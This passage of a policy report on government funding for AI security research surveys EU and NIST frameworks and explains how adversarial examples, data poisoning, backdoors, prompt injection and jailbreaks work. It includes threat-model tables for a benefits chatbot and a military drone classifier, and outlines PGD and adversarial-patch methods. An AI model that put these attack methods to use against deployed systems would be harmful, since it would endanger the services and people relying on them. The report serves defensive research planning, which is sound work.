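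The Commission named adversarial attacks, backdoors and data poisoning. It suggested methods such as adversarial training for altered inputs, and anomaly detection and provenance tracking for poisoned data. A third strand, "Private AI", covers keeping sensitive data confidential while a model trains on it or uses it, for instance in a government department. The Commission did not name prompt injection, jailbreaks or model theft, although a team might be able to propose work on them under "new attack families".

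The Commission described the results it wanted without numbers. One expected outcome of the call is AI models "capable of resisting different classes of adversarial manipulation", but the Commission did not specify how strong an attacker the models must resist, what attack success rate would be acceptable or whether testers must use adaptive attacks. Each team will presumably choose its own measures, which may make the projects' results hard to compare.

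The Commission also did little to spread funding across research on different attacks. A proposal has to contribute to only one of four outcomes, one of which is privacy-preserving AI, so the best-scoring proposals could all concentrate on privacy. For the neighbouring topic, on hardware and software, the Commission reserved grants for the two best hardware proposals and the best proposal on software supply chains, provided they were good enough. A similar rule would suit a call that covers several kinds of attack.

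SecureAI grants are "innovation actions", Horizon Europe's category for work close to practical use, such as prototypes and demonstrations. This category suits tools that trace where data came from, which engineers can build now, better than defences against adversarial examples, where researchers still lack a method reliable enough to turn into a product.

In 2027 the cybersecurity call will include €24.8 million for AI, this time as research and innovation grants. The money is mainly for using AI to detect and respond to threats. Horizon Europe expects applicants to consider attacks on their own AI tools, but no topic in the call is devoted to protecting AI.

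Only organisations established in the EU or in countries associated with the programme can take part, and the Commission excluded those controlled by other countries or their companies. A European subsidiary of an American AI company therefore cannot join a project. This prevents foreign owners from obtaining the results, but it may mean that researchers can study many of the most capable closed models only as ordinary customers, with black-box access.

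### Attacks listed in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, creates demand for AI security research but does not itself fund any. Article 15 requires developers to give high-risk AI systems an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. These systems include software that screens job applicants or helps keep an electricity network safe. The article lists the AI-specific problems that developers' measures should address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

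The list would need some revision before a funder could use it. In the Act, model poisoning means tampering with pre-trained components, whereas the AI Security Institute uses the term for direct changes to a model's weights. Article 15 does not define confidentiality attacks, which probably include model inversion and might include extraction. The list also includes model flaws, which are weaknesses rather than attacks. It does not name prompt injection or jailbreaks, though a lawyer could argue that they are inputs designed to make a model err.

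The most useful research question is what "appropriate" means in Article 15. If attacks on a recruitment tool succeed one time in ten, neither the developer nor a regulator can tell from the article whether that is good enough, or which attacks to try when measuring the rate. The article tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but it names only accuracy and robustness and leaves security to a general phrase about other relevant metrics. In Article 15, robustness mostly concerns errors and faults, so the benchmarks could neglect deliberate attacks.

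Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models against attacks and adequately protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. This comes closer to covering theft of the weights than Article 15 does.

The Act may already influence research funding. SecureAI applicants must comply with it, and both the SecureAI topic and Article 15 cover poisoning and adversarial examples. But Ntalampiras and colleagues had described both attacks before the Act became law, so the Commission might have chosen them anyway.

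### Comparing the models

The British and European arrangements represent four ways to organise research, and a government can use more than one of them.

| Model | Example | Attacks named | Public money | How progress is judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated laboratory | AI Security Institute | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, data poisoning, tampering with weights | £60 million a year planned from 2026/27, for all its work | Objectives without dates or targets |
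| Dedicated laboratory | LASR | Supply-chain risks, including those in pre-trained models | £8.2 million at launch | General aims without targets |
| Funded programme | Horizon Europe's SecureAI | Adversarial attacks, backdoors, data poisoning | €21.2 million in 2026 | Expected outcomes without numbers |
| Expert research agenda | Ntalampiras and colleagues, for ENISA | Flaws in libraries, data poisoning, adversarial examples, model stealing | None attached | No tests of success for the proposed research |
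| Legal requirement | Article 15 of the AI Act | Data and model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks | None for research | An "appropriate" level of security |

A dedicated laboratory can respond fastest to a new attack because its staff can start work without waiting for another plan or funding call. They may also see unreleased models and secret intelligence that other researchers cannot. But a laboratory is close to the government of the day, and Britain changed its institute's name and emphasis only 15 months after founding it. If a laboratory works partly in secret, outsiders will find its results hard to check.

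A funded programme pays several teams, so one team's mistake matters less and teams can try to break each other's defences. It also draws on people who would never join a government laboratory. However, applicants have to follow the text of the call. Horizon Europe fixed its topics for 2026 and 2027 in one document, so a team that wants to study an attack outside those topics may have to wait for the next document.

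An expert agenda costs little and can draw attention to a problem before an agency has a budget for it, as ENISA's did with model stealing. On its own it is the weakest of the four, because nobody has to act on it. It can also age quickly. ENISA published its list about two years after most of the work was done. An agenda is probably most useful when a funder has already agreed to turn some of its questions into a funding call.

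Legal requirements outlast a budget cycle and give companies a reason to spend their own money, but they work best when someone already knows how to meet them. Requiring developers to guard against data poisoning will not produce a reliable way to detect it, and developers with no agreed test to pass may do only the minimum. A government with such a law has good reason to fund the tests first, since every developer covered by the law would need them.

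## Setting the scope: which attackers, systems and attacks

Governments' research plans have mostly listed attacks without specifying who would carry them out or against which systems. This leaves more possible work than any funder could cover. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI and defences against them, on a single preprint site between 2021 and July 2024. Security staff also want a shorter list. In slides for a January 2026 workshop, NIST (2026) reported that chief information security officers were already fully occupied with current operations and "could benefit from prioritization".

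An author can narrow the subject by choosing an attacker, a system and an attack for each research question. Those choices depend on how AI systems fail, what real attackers do, and what the government uses AI for.

### The NIST taxonomy as a checklist

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. A roadmap author can specify all five before writing a research question.

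The type of AI is either predictive, which gives an input a label or a number, or generative, which produces text, images or other content. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that most industrial applications were still predictive, so a section written only about chatbots could miss much of the AI in use. The stage is either training or deployment.

The taxonomy lists three attacker goals for predictive AI. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system, for instance with inputs that take the model unusually long to process. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy attack reveals information about the training data or the model. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the developer's restrictions on harmful uses.

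Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the labels, the model, its source code and its inputs after deployment, plus the ability to submit queries. Small differences in capability can change the research. For example, an attacker who can add photographs to a dataset but not label them needs a different poisoning method from one who can do both. The last dimension, the attacker's knowledge, ranges from black-box to white-box.

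A completed set might describe a bank customer (the attacker) whose payments pass through a fraud detector (predictive, deployed). The customer wants a fraudulent payment approved (integrity), can make payments and see which ones go through (queries), and knows nothing else about the model (black-box). A funder could then ask how many attempts the customer needs and whether the bank could notice them in time.

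The taxonomy also gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection. Funders could use the codes in calls for proposals to reduce the risk that applicants and reviewers interpret a term differently. But the codes overlap. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) point out in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, that model poisoning has three codes and that two other codes describe identical attacks with different objectives. They instead sort attacks into eleven types by technique. A roadmap could name each attack by its technique and use the NIST dimensions to describe the attacker.

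On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published SP 2400-102, a draft successor to the March 2025 edition. It keeps the hierarchy of life-cycle stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge, but NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agentic systems and defences against them. The 2025 edition has less than a page on agent security, whereas the draft has a separate index of attacks on agents, so a funder will be able to refer to each attack individually. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026 and may change the draft afterwards, so authors who use the new index should cite the draft by date and check the codes against the final version.

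### How an AI vulnerability differs from a software bug

Developers often cannot fix a flaw in an AI model the way they usually fix a bug in ordinary software, by correcting the faulty lines and sending every user a patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) explains why, drawing on a July 2022 workshop organised by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center.

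AI vulnerabilities are statistical and usually come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so developers find them hard to predict before training the model. Testers cannot try every possible input. Fixing a flaw may require expensive retraining, which can make the model worse at its ordinary work, and sometimes no fix is feasible. Musser and colleagues therefore expected developers to put more effort into limiting the damage from known flaws and less into removing them.

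It can also be unclear what counts as a vulnerability. A person wearing sunglasses may defeat a face-recognition system deliberately or by accident.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives a mathematical argument against relying on patches. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement, to prove that no set of guardrails can be robust against all adversarial prompts. NIST (2026) concluded that the proof supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. A roadmap should therefore not require a chatbot that nobody can ever jailbreak, but it could set targets for how much effort a successful attack takes and how quickly a developer can detect and block one, because researchers can measure both.

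Many models may share a flaw, so an input that attackers craft using their own model sometimes transfers to one they cannot inspect. Musser and colleagues noted that some organisations retrain a model continually or fine-tune separate copies of it, and that an attack or defence that works on one version may then fail on another. How far attacks transfer is a good research question for a government because the answer affects whether a flaw in one department's system is also a problem for other departments.

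Some specialists argue that organisations can deal with much of the threat to AI systems through ordinary security. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies would do better to change the system around a model than to make the model resistant to attack. For example, a developer can use cryptographic signatures to check that nobody has altered a dataset since its owner signed it. NIST takes a related approach in its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which it organised around the outcomes in its general Cybersecurity Framework.

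Raff and colleagues support their argument with a calculation. Suppose a model has accuracy *A*, attacks make up a share *p* of its inputs, and every attack succeeds. A robust version resists the attacks but loses *z* in accuracy on all inputs. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the two versions break even when *z = Ap*. For a model that is 95 per cent accurate and faces attacks on 1 per cent of inputs, the robust version must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth having. The calculation leaves out the cost of training, which they say can easily be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

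The result depends heavily on assuming that a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal harm. If an attack does ten times as much harm, the same method shows that the robust version is better as long as its accuracy is above about 86 per cent. The share of attacks may also rise above 1 per cent, since attackers will return to a weakness that benefits them.

Ordinary precautions also leave some problems unsolved. A signature does not show that the data was clean when its owner signed it, and an assistant that summarises e-mail has to read messages from strangers. Public research money is best spent on these remaining problems, so a call for proposals should require applicants to state which precautions they assume an organisation has already taken.

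### What real attackers do

Many research attacks use gradients, which show what small changes to an input would most increase the model's error. To compute them, an attacker needs the model's internals or a similar model to practise on. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, for evidence that attackers outside research use gradients. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

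Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small number of the others, they found evasion techniques known for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been among the uncertain ones. Apruzzese and colleagues considered whether real attackers compute gradients and concluded, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

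They also showed that researchers poorly measure the effort and money that attacks take. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their expertise in the subject. A criminal might well prefer the faster method, yet none of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 counted people's time, and only three gave any cost in dollars.

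Surveys of practitioners show how often attackers would have the access that researchers assume. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access in one of their projects.

| Attack | Share of participants whose systems gave outsiders the necessary access |
|---|---|
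| White-box adversarial examples | 4.1% |
| Backdoor planted directly in the training data | 4.7% |
| Black-box adversarial examples | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | 35.3% |

Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume attackers can do more than they can in practice. Of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, but fewer than 11 per cent of the study's participants took that much of their data from public sources. Most papers on black-box adversarial examples described attacks that needed 100 to 1,000 queries, whereas participants more often allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

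The survey also found that almost half the participants fine-tuned models made by third parties. These models could already contain backdoors, so attackers could get in without touching anyone's training data. However, Grosse and colleagues measured opportunities for attack, not actual attacks, and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their figures provide little evidence about prompt injection.

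The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is patchier. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection, but relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues. The attacker in GAO's June 2026 case, who tested malicious code with AI agents, was also guessing, but agents could make guessing take much less effort.

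A lack of reported attacks is also weak evidence that no attacks are happening. After a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST listed monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing about incidents as areas that need more work. Better records would help a government choose its threat models, so the scope could include research on how to collect them.

### Why research may have to come before attacks

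The main argument for funding research on sophisticated attacks now, despite this evidence, is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. They may be guessing because guessing still succeeds, and they would have more reason to learn harder methods once defenders had blocked the easy ones.

Attacks that use gradients and attacks that rely on trial and error are also more alike than they seem. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which tests a malware detector in commercial use, considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best result at each step. It assumes that this attacker would otherwise follow much the same strategy as one who can use gradients. Gradient-based tests can therefore expose weaknesses that a patient attacker might find by trial and error.

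Participants in the CSET and Stanford workshop agreed that attacks on AI would probably become more common, especially where criminals could make money or states could gain a strategic advantage. They wanted work on defences to begin before that happened. The argument for starting early is particularly strong for military systems, which may not face a determined attacker until a war starts.

This doesn't justify funding research on every attack that researchers can imagine. A reasonable rule is to require applicants to explain how an attacker could get the assumed access and how much money and working time the attack would take. White-box research easily meets this requirement if the model's weights are public or an enemy might capture them. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

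### Two systems, two sets of priorities

Two hypothetical systems show how much the threat model matters. The first is a chatbot that answers questions about public benefits, reads documents that claimants upload, and can look up their cases.

| Attacker and goal | Access | Attack | Research question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster who wants details of a claimant's case (privacy) | Can send the claimant a letter, which the claimant then uploads | Prompt injection | Can the chatbot use an untrusted document without following instructions in it? |
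| A user who wants help with a false claim (misuse) | Can submit queries | Jailbreak | How long does an unskilled user need to get past the safeguards? |
| A data broker who wants to know who has claimed benefits (privacy) | Can submit queries | Membership inference, which tests whether a person's record was in the training data | How much do answers reveal if the developer trained the model on past cases? |
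| A vandal who wants to slow the service (availability) | Can submit queries | Inputs that take a long time to process | Probably none, since the agency can limit the length and number of queries |

The second is an image classifier that identifies military vehicles in pictures from drones.

| Attacker and goal | Access | Attack | Research question |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opposing army that wants to hide its vehicles (integrity) | Can repaint or cover vehicles, but cannot query the classifier | Adversarial examples developed on a similar model | How often do such attacks transfer, at different distances and angles? |
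| The same army after capturing a drone | Can read the weights, if the drone carries them | Adversarial examples designed for this classifier | How well does the classifier work against someone who has its weights? |
| A foreign intelligence service that wants the classifier to ignore certain markings (integrity) | Can tamper with a pre-trained model that the contractor uses | Backdoor | Can a buyer find a backdoor without knowing the trigger? |

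The chatbot has many potential attackers, most with little skill, who can try repeatedly. Its operator needs research on prompt injection and ways to detect repeated attempts. White-box research matters less, unless the agency built the chatbot on a model with public weights. The classifier has fewer attackers, but they have more money and good reason to keep a method secret until they need it. Its operator needs white-box tests, trials with real vehicles and ways to find backdoors. Jailbreaks are irrelevant to the classifier because it doesn't refuse requests.

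The harm from a successful attack also differs. If a user tricks the chatbot into giving a wrong answer, the harm may be similar to that of an ordinary mistake. An enemy army that can reliably hide its vehicles could do far more damage than occasional errors would, so by Raff and colleagues' method the military could accept a larger loss of accuracy for robustness.

### Scope decisions to record

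An author should record which borderline subjects are in scope and why. For each one that is out of scope, the author should also name the programme that covers it or state that none does.

Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" for both leaks of training data and model extraction. A roadmap author who excluded privacy because another programme funded it could therefore exclude model theft by accident. It is safer to decide separately whether to include each one.

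Jailbreaks belong in scope if the government uses or regulates general-purpose chatbots. In that case, the section should limit the research to whether safeguards work, and a policy process should decide what a model should refuse.

Agents are hard to leave out of the scope now that NIST's draft focuses on them. Whether to include them depends mainly on what counts as the system. Musser and colleagues distinguish an AI model (the trained parameters) from an AI system, which also includes sensors, software, rules and hardware. If the scope covers only models, a team could get a model to follow fewer hidden instructions without studying what an agent can do with its user's files and accounts.

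Of these subjects, hardware is the easiest for every programme to overlook. Kiribuchi and colleagues include Rowhammer, an attack in which rapid, repeated access to one part of a computer's memory alters data stored nearby. A roadmap's author could leave general hardware flaws to conventional cybersecurity, as Vassilev and colleagues do, but keep questions specific to AI, such as how to protect the model weights on a captured drone.

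The supply chain should normally be in scope because many developers build on other people's models, but the author still has to decide how far back along it to go. Kiribuchi and colleagues include code injection, in which an attacker hides malicious code in a model's files, and note that the March 2025 NIST taxonomy does not cover it. Existing security tools may catch some of that code, but a backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, and finding it is a research problem.

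## Setting research questions on adversarial examples

Researchers have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, yet the best-defended image classifiers still misclassify about a quarter of attacked images, even on a simple test with ten classes. Another general call for better defences would probably produce more papers without lowering that error rate much. Writing narrower questions requires knowing why the attack works, what the two main defences achieve, and where progress has slowed.

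### Why small changes fool models

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the field's usual test set, consists of colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships, cats and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so the model has 3,072 inputs.

The attacker wants to increase the loss, the same measure of error that the developer reduced in training, without changing any input much. For a model *f* and a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that solves this problem:

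maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with no input changing by more than *ε*

On CIFAR-10 the bound *ε* is usually 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by up to 8, or about 3 per cent of the range. A change this small is usually hard to see.

A linear model shows why this is enough. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and calls the picture a ship if the total score is above zero. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 8/255 from every input with a positive weight and adds 8/255 to every input with a negative one. All the changes now push the score the same way. If the average weight has a size of 0.01, the score moves by:

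8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

A picture's score drops from 0.5 to −0.46, so the model no longer classifies it as a ship, even though each input contributes only about 0.0003 to the drop.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.01, adding or subtracting 8/255 at random would typically move the score by about 0.017. A model can therefore perform well on grainy photographs and still fail against an attacker.

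An attacker can treat a neural network as if it were linear over a short distance. In projected gradient descent, the attacker computes the gradient, moves every input a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any input that has gone past the bound, and repeats.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) proposed a geometric explanation as an alternative to linearity. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence. For an undefended network, these pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space comes close to every photograph, so a small change to a photograph is enough to move it into the set.

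Salvatore and colleagues found that, among 18 networks, those with smaller sets resisted attacks better. This correlation does not prove that shrinking the set would make a model robust. It is also unclear whether making models see more like people would help. Across 144 models, Hoak, Li and McDaniel found only a weak overall correlation between similarity to human vision and resistance to attack.

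Theory has not settled whether adversarial examples are inevitable. Some proofs that they must exist assume that the images in a class are widely spread out. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that natural images are concentrated in small regions, so those proofs do not apply to them. The proofs therefore give funders no reason to treat the problem as hopeless.

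### Transfer between models and attacks on physical objects

Keeping a model's weights secret is only partial protection, because an attacker can design an attack on a substitute model and try it on the real target. In the linear case, suppose the target's weights have the same sizes as the substitute's and the same signs for three-quarters of the inputs. The altered picture then moves the target's score half as much as the substitute's, or by about 0.48, which may still be enough. *Security for AI*, a report by Velasquez, Ewetz and colleagues on a 2022 meeting of US researchers, describes attackers who train the substitute on the target's answers.

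Attacks on physical objects are harder than digital attacks, in which the attacker sets every input directly. A camera captures the altered object, so the alteration has to work across different lighting, distances and angles. Velasquez and colleagues list several demonstrations that did, including stickers, 3D-printed objects, and spectacles that fooled face recognition.

One common method produces an adversarial patch, which an attacker can print and stick on or near an object. The attacker starts with a plain grey patch, pastes it onto many pictures at different sizes, positions and angles, and adjusts its colours until the model misclassifies as many of the pictures as possible. In one experiment that Velasquez and colleagues cite, a patch covering 2 per cent of the picture worked without touching the object the model was supposed to recognise.

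A patch changes a few pixels a great deal, whereas the 8/255 bound allows a small change to every pixel. A model that resists one kind of attack may not resist the other. Patches are often bright and easy to spot, but that helps only if someone is looking at the images. Some defences limit how much any small area of the image can influence the model's answer, and a few of these have mathematical guarantees.

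### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, builds the attacker's problem into the developer's. The developer chooses the model's weights *θ* to solve:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

The inner part finds the worst permitted change to each training picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those altered pictures. Because the weights keep changing, the developer has to generate new attacks throughout training.

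The method therefore takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that developers commonly attack each CIFAR-10 picture in ten steps, which makes a round of training take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The result is also specific to the changes used in training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained models on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The trained models handled new shapes but not new colours. Six people who took a similar test identified more than 93 per cent of the pictures at every level of difficulty.

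Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. One explanation is that models rely on patterns that are useful on average but easy for an attacker to alter, and robust models have to give these up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The defended models were less accurate on ordinary pictures by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 bound, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, at a bound of 4/255.

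Using Raff and colleagues' method, we can see that whether a defence is worth the accuracy it loses on ordinary pictures depends on how often attacks occur. Bunzel's defended ImageNet models correctly classify an average of 73 per cent of ordinary pictures and 47 per cent of attacked ones. The undefended versions average about 82 per cent on ordinary pictures and can be expected to get almost no attacked ones right. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the defended model is better only when attacks make up more than about 15 per cent of inputs. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold is just under 2 per cent.

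Larger training runs may reduce the accuracy lost through adversarial training. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, applied adversarial training to a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, using a web dataset of about a billion examples. Without training on ImageNet's labels, the model correctly classified 74.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures when not under attack and 60.0 per cent when under attack. An undefended CLIP model from OpenAI scored 76.6 per cent without an attack and zero with one.

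The 1.8-point difference on ordinary pictures probably understates how much the defence reduces accuracy. The defended model was larger and had more training data, so an undefended model with the same advantages might have scored higher. Wang and colleagues also note that adversarial training often requires 5 to 10 times more computing power, which few university groups could afford at this scale.

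### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a better attack may succeed where the known ones fail. Randomised smoothing provides such a guarantee and works with almost any classifier. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing the method.

The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and asks the model to classify them all. The most common answer wins. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If the winning class has a probability of at least *p* on a noisy copy, with *p* above one half, then no change shorter than the following radius can alter the result:

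*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The guarantee holds because an attacker can only shift the centre of the noise. A shift of length *R* lowers the predicted class's probability to one half at worst, so any shorter shift leaves the prediction unchanged.

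The radius is an ordinary geometric distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers less than it might seem to.

| Change to the picture | Length | Within a radius of 1.16? |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 to every input of a CIFAR-10 picture | 1.09 | Yes |
| 8/255 to every input of a CIFAR-10 picture | 1.74 | No |
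| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 | No |
| 1/255 to every input of a 224 × 224 picture | 1.52 | No |

The guarantee therefore does not cover the largest changes that the standard CIFAR-10 test allows attackers to make. It also does not cover most sticker attacks, and turning or moving an object usually changes the picture by far more than the radius. The same radius allows a smaller average change to each input value in a larger picture.

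More noise does not necessarily help. A *σ* of 0.5 is half the range from black to white, so the copies are already very grainy, and more noise makes the model less certain. If *p* falls to 0.6, the radius shrinks to about 0.13. The operator also has to estimate *p* from a sample, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Classifying many copies of each picture may also be too slow for a moving vehicle.

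Finally, smoothing guarantees only that the model's answer will stay the same, so it can certify a wrong answer, such as labelling a tank as a lorry.

### How robust the best models are

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to estimate robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly when someone attacks them. The estimate is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might succeed more often. The tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, publish with their software list these models first:

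| Test set and largest change per input | Robust accuracy | Same model on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

Undefended models score zero under attack on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 entry from 2019 scored 59.53 per cent, and the best score rose by about 14 points over the next five years.

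The newest entries on RobustBench date from 2024, and Bunzel's July 2026 survey of the leaderboard also found no later CIFAR-10 models. Bunzel reports 75.28 per cent robust accuracy for the top model, while Croce and colleagues list the same model at 73.10 per cent. Anyone who sets a target against RobustBench should record which table the baseline came from and the table's date.

Bartoldson and colleagues currently lead Croce and colleagues' table for CIFAR-10. To estimate how far their approach could go, they trained models of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90 per cent, even with unlimited computing power. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations,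 about a billionth as many.

In a small test by Bartoldson and colleagues, people also scored about 90 per cent on these pictures. In roughly one picture in ten, the attack had changed the content so much that the original label no longer fitted, so 100 per cent would not be a sensible goal for this benchmark.

Later work supports the view that adding data alone improves robustness slowly. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a drop of 13.4 points. If the data trend held, halving the success rate against a model trained on 1.2 million images would take more than 500,000 times as much data.

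The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the effects of size and data are partly mixed. Zimmerli and colleagues used visible distortions, such as masks and changes of style, and did not tailor them to each model, so the trend may not hold for worst-case changes. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, from the DINOv2 family, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as much data.

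Results outside standard image classification are more hopeful. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that larger text classifiers need a smaller share of their original training compute to reach a given level of robustness. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that some models that handle both images and text resist attacks better when they use more compute to answer. Most of the models tested were small, so it is too early to rely on either result for large vision systems.

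Defences that take less compute to train are also appearing. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each picture and then smoothed it with a filter that preserves edges. Combined with adversarial training, this method came second on AutoAttack with about 35 per cent of the training compute of leading defences.

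The noise complicates the comparison, however. It raised one smaller model's score from 58.28 to 67.24 per cent under standard AutoAttack, but only to 62.36 per cent under a version that allows for randomness, so more than half the apparent gain disappeared. RobustBench normally excludes randomised defences because they often make attacks harder to compute without making the model much more robust. Several other defences also looked strong until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

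Even reliable scores describe only one kind of attack at one strength. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the permitted change in *Adversarial Frontiers*, all ten ImageNet models they ranked moved by at least two places. They also note that existing benchmarks do not cover sparse changes, which alter only a few inputs. In an earlier benchmark cited in *Auto-ART*, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below random guessing.

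### From GARD to SABER

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) tried to deal with the problem of narrow defences. DARPA wanted defences against broad classes of attack, a theory of what makes a model hard to fool, and a way to test defences in realistic scenarios.

GARD's clearest results were tools for other researchers. Its teams released Armory, software for running repeatable tests, and helped develop the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that began at IBM. They also released APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real settings, which Velasquez and colleagues considered a promising start for evaluating patch attacks. Judging by the RobustBench scores and the results on multiple attacks, researchers have not developed the broad defence, so shared tests seem to have been the more achievable aim.

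In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to prospective contractors, the programme manager of GARD's successor, SABER, argued that the security risks of AI on the battlefield were unknown because nobody had demonstrated attacks on it in operational settings. He added that most academic work ignored physically possible attacks and the full system around the model. Unlike GARD, SABER is therefore meant to build a red team that attacks systems the military has already developed, in the places where it will use them.

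The red team can combine physical changes, adversarial examples, conventional hacking and electronic warfare such as jamming. The attack must affect the AI, so a break-in that only shuts down a computer is out of scope. Bastian planned two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second, it tries to make a drone fail its mission.

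Bastian proposed to score the red team with this formula:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*<sub>P</sub>*P* + *θ*<sub>T</sub>*T* + *θ*<sub>C</sub>*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the three weights *θ* add up to one. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, *P* is 0.5. With *T* at 0.4, *C* at 0.6 and equal weights, *R* is 2. The third of four experiments in each exercise has to raise *R* by 20 per cent over the first, to 2.4 here.

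Counting time and cost fills a gap that Apruzzese and colleagues found in academic research. But because *R* is a single score, the red team could reach its target by working faster and more cheaply without slowing the vehicle any further. *R* also measures the attackers' skill, so SABER could meet all its targets without making any system safer. A roadmap that copies the format would need a matching programme to fix the weaknesses the red team finds.

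### Four questions to fund

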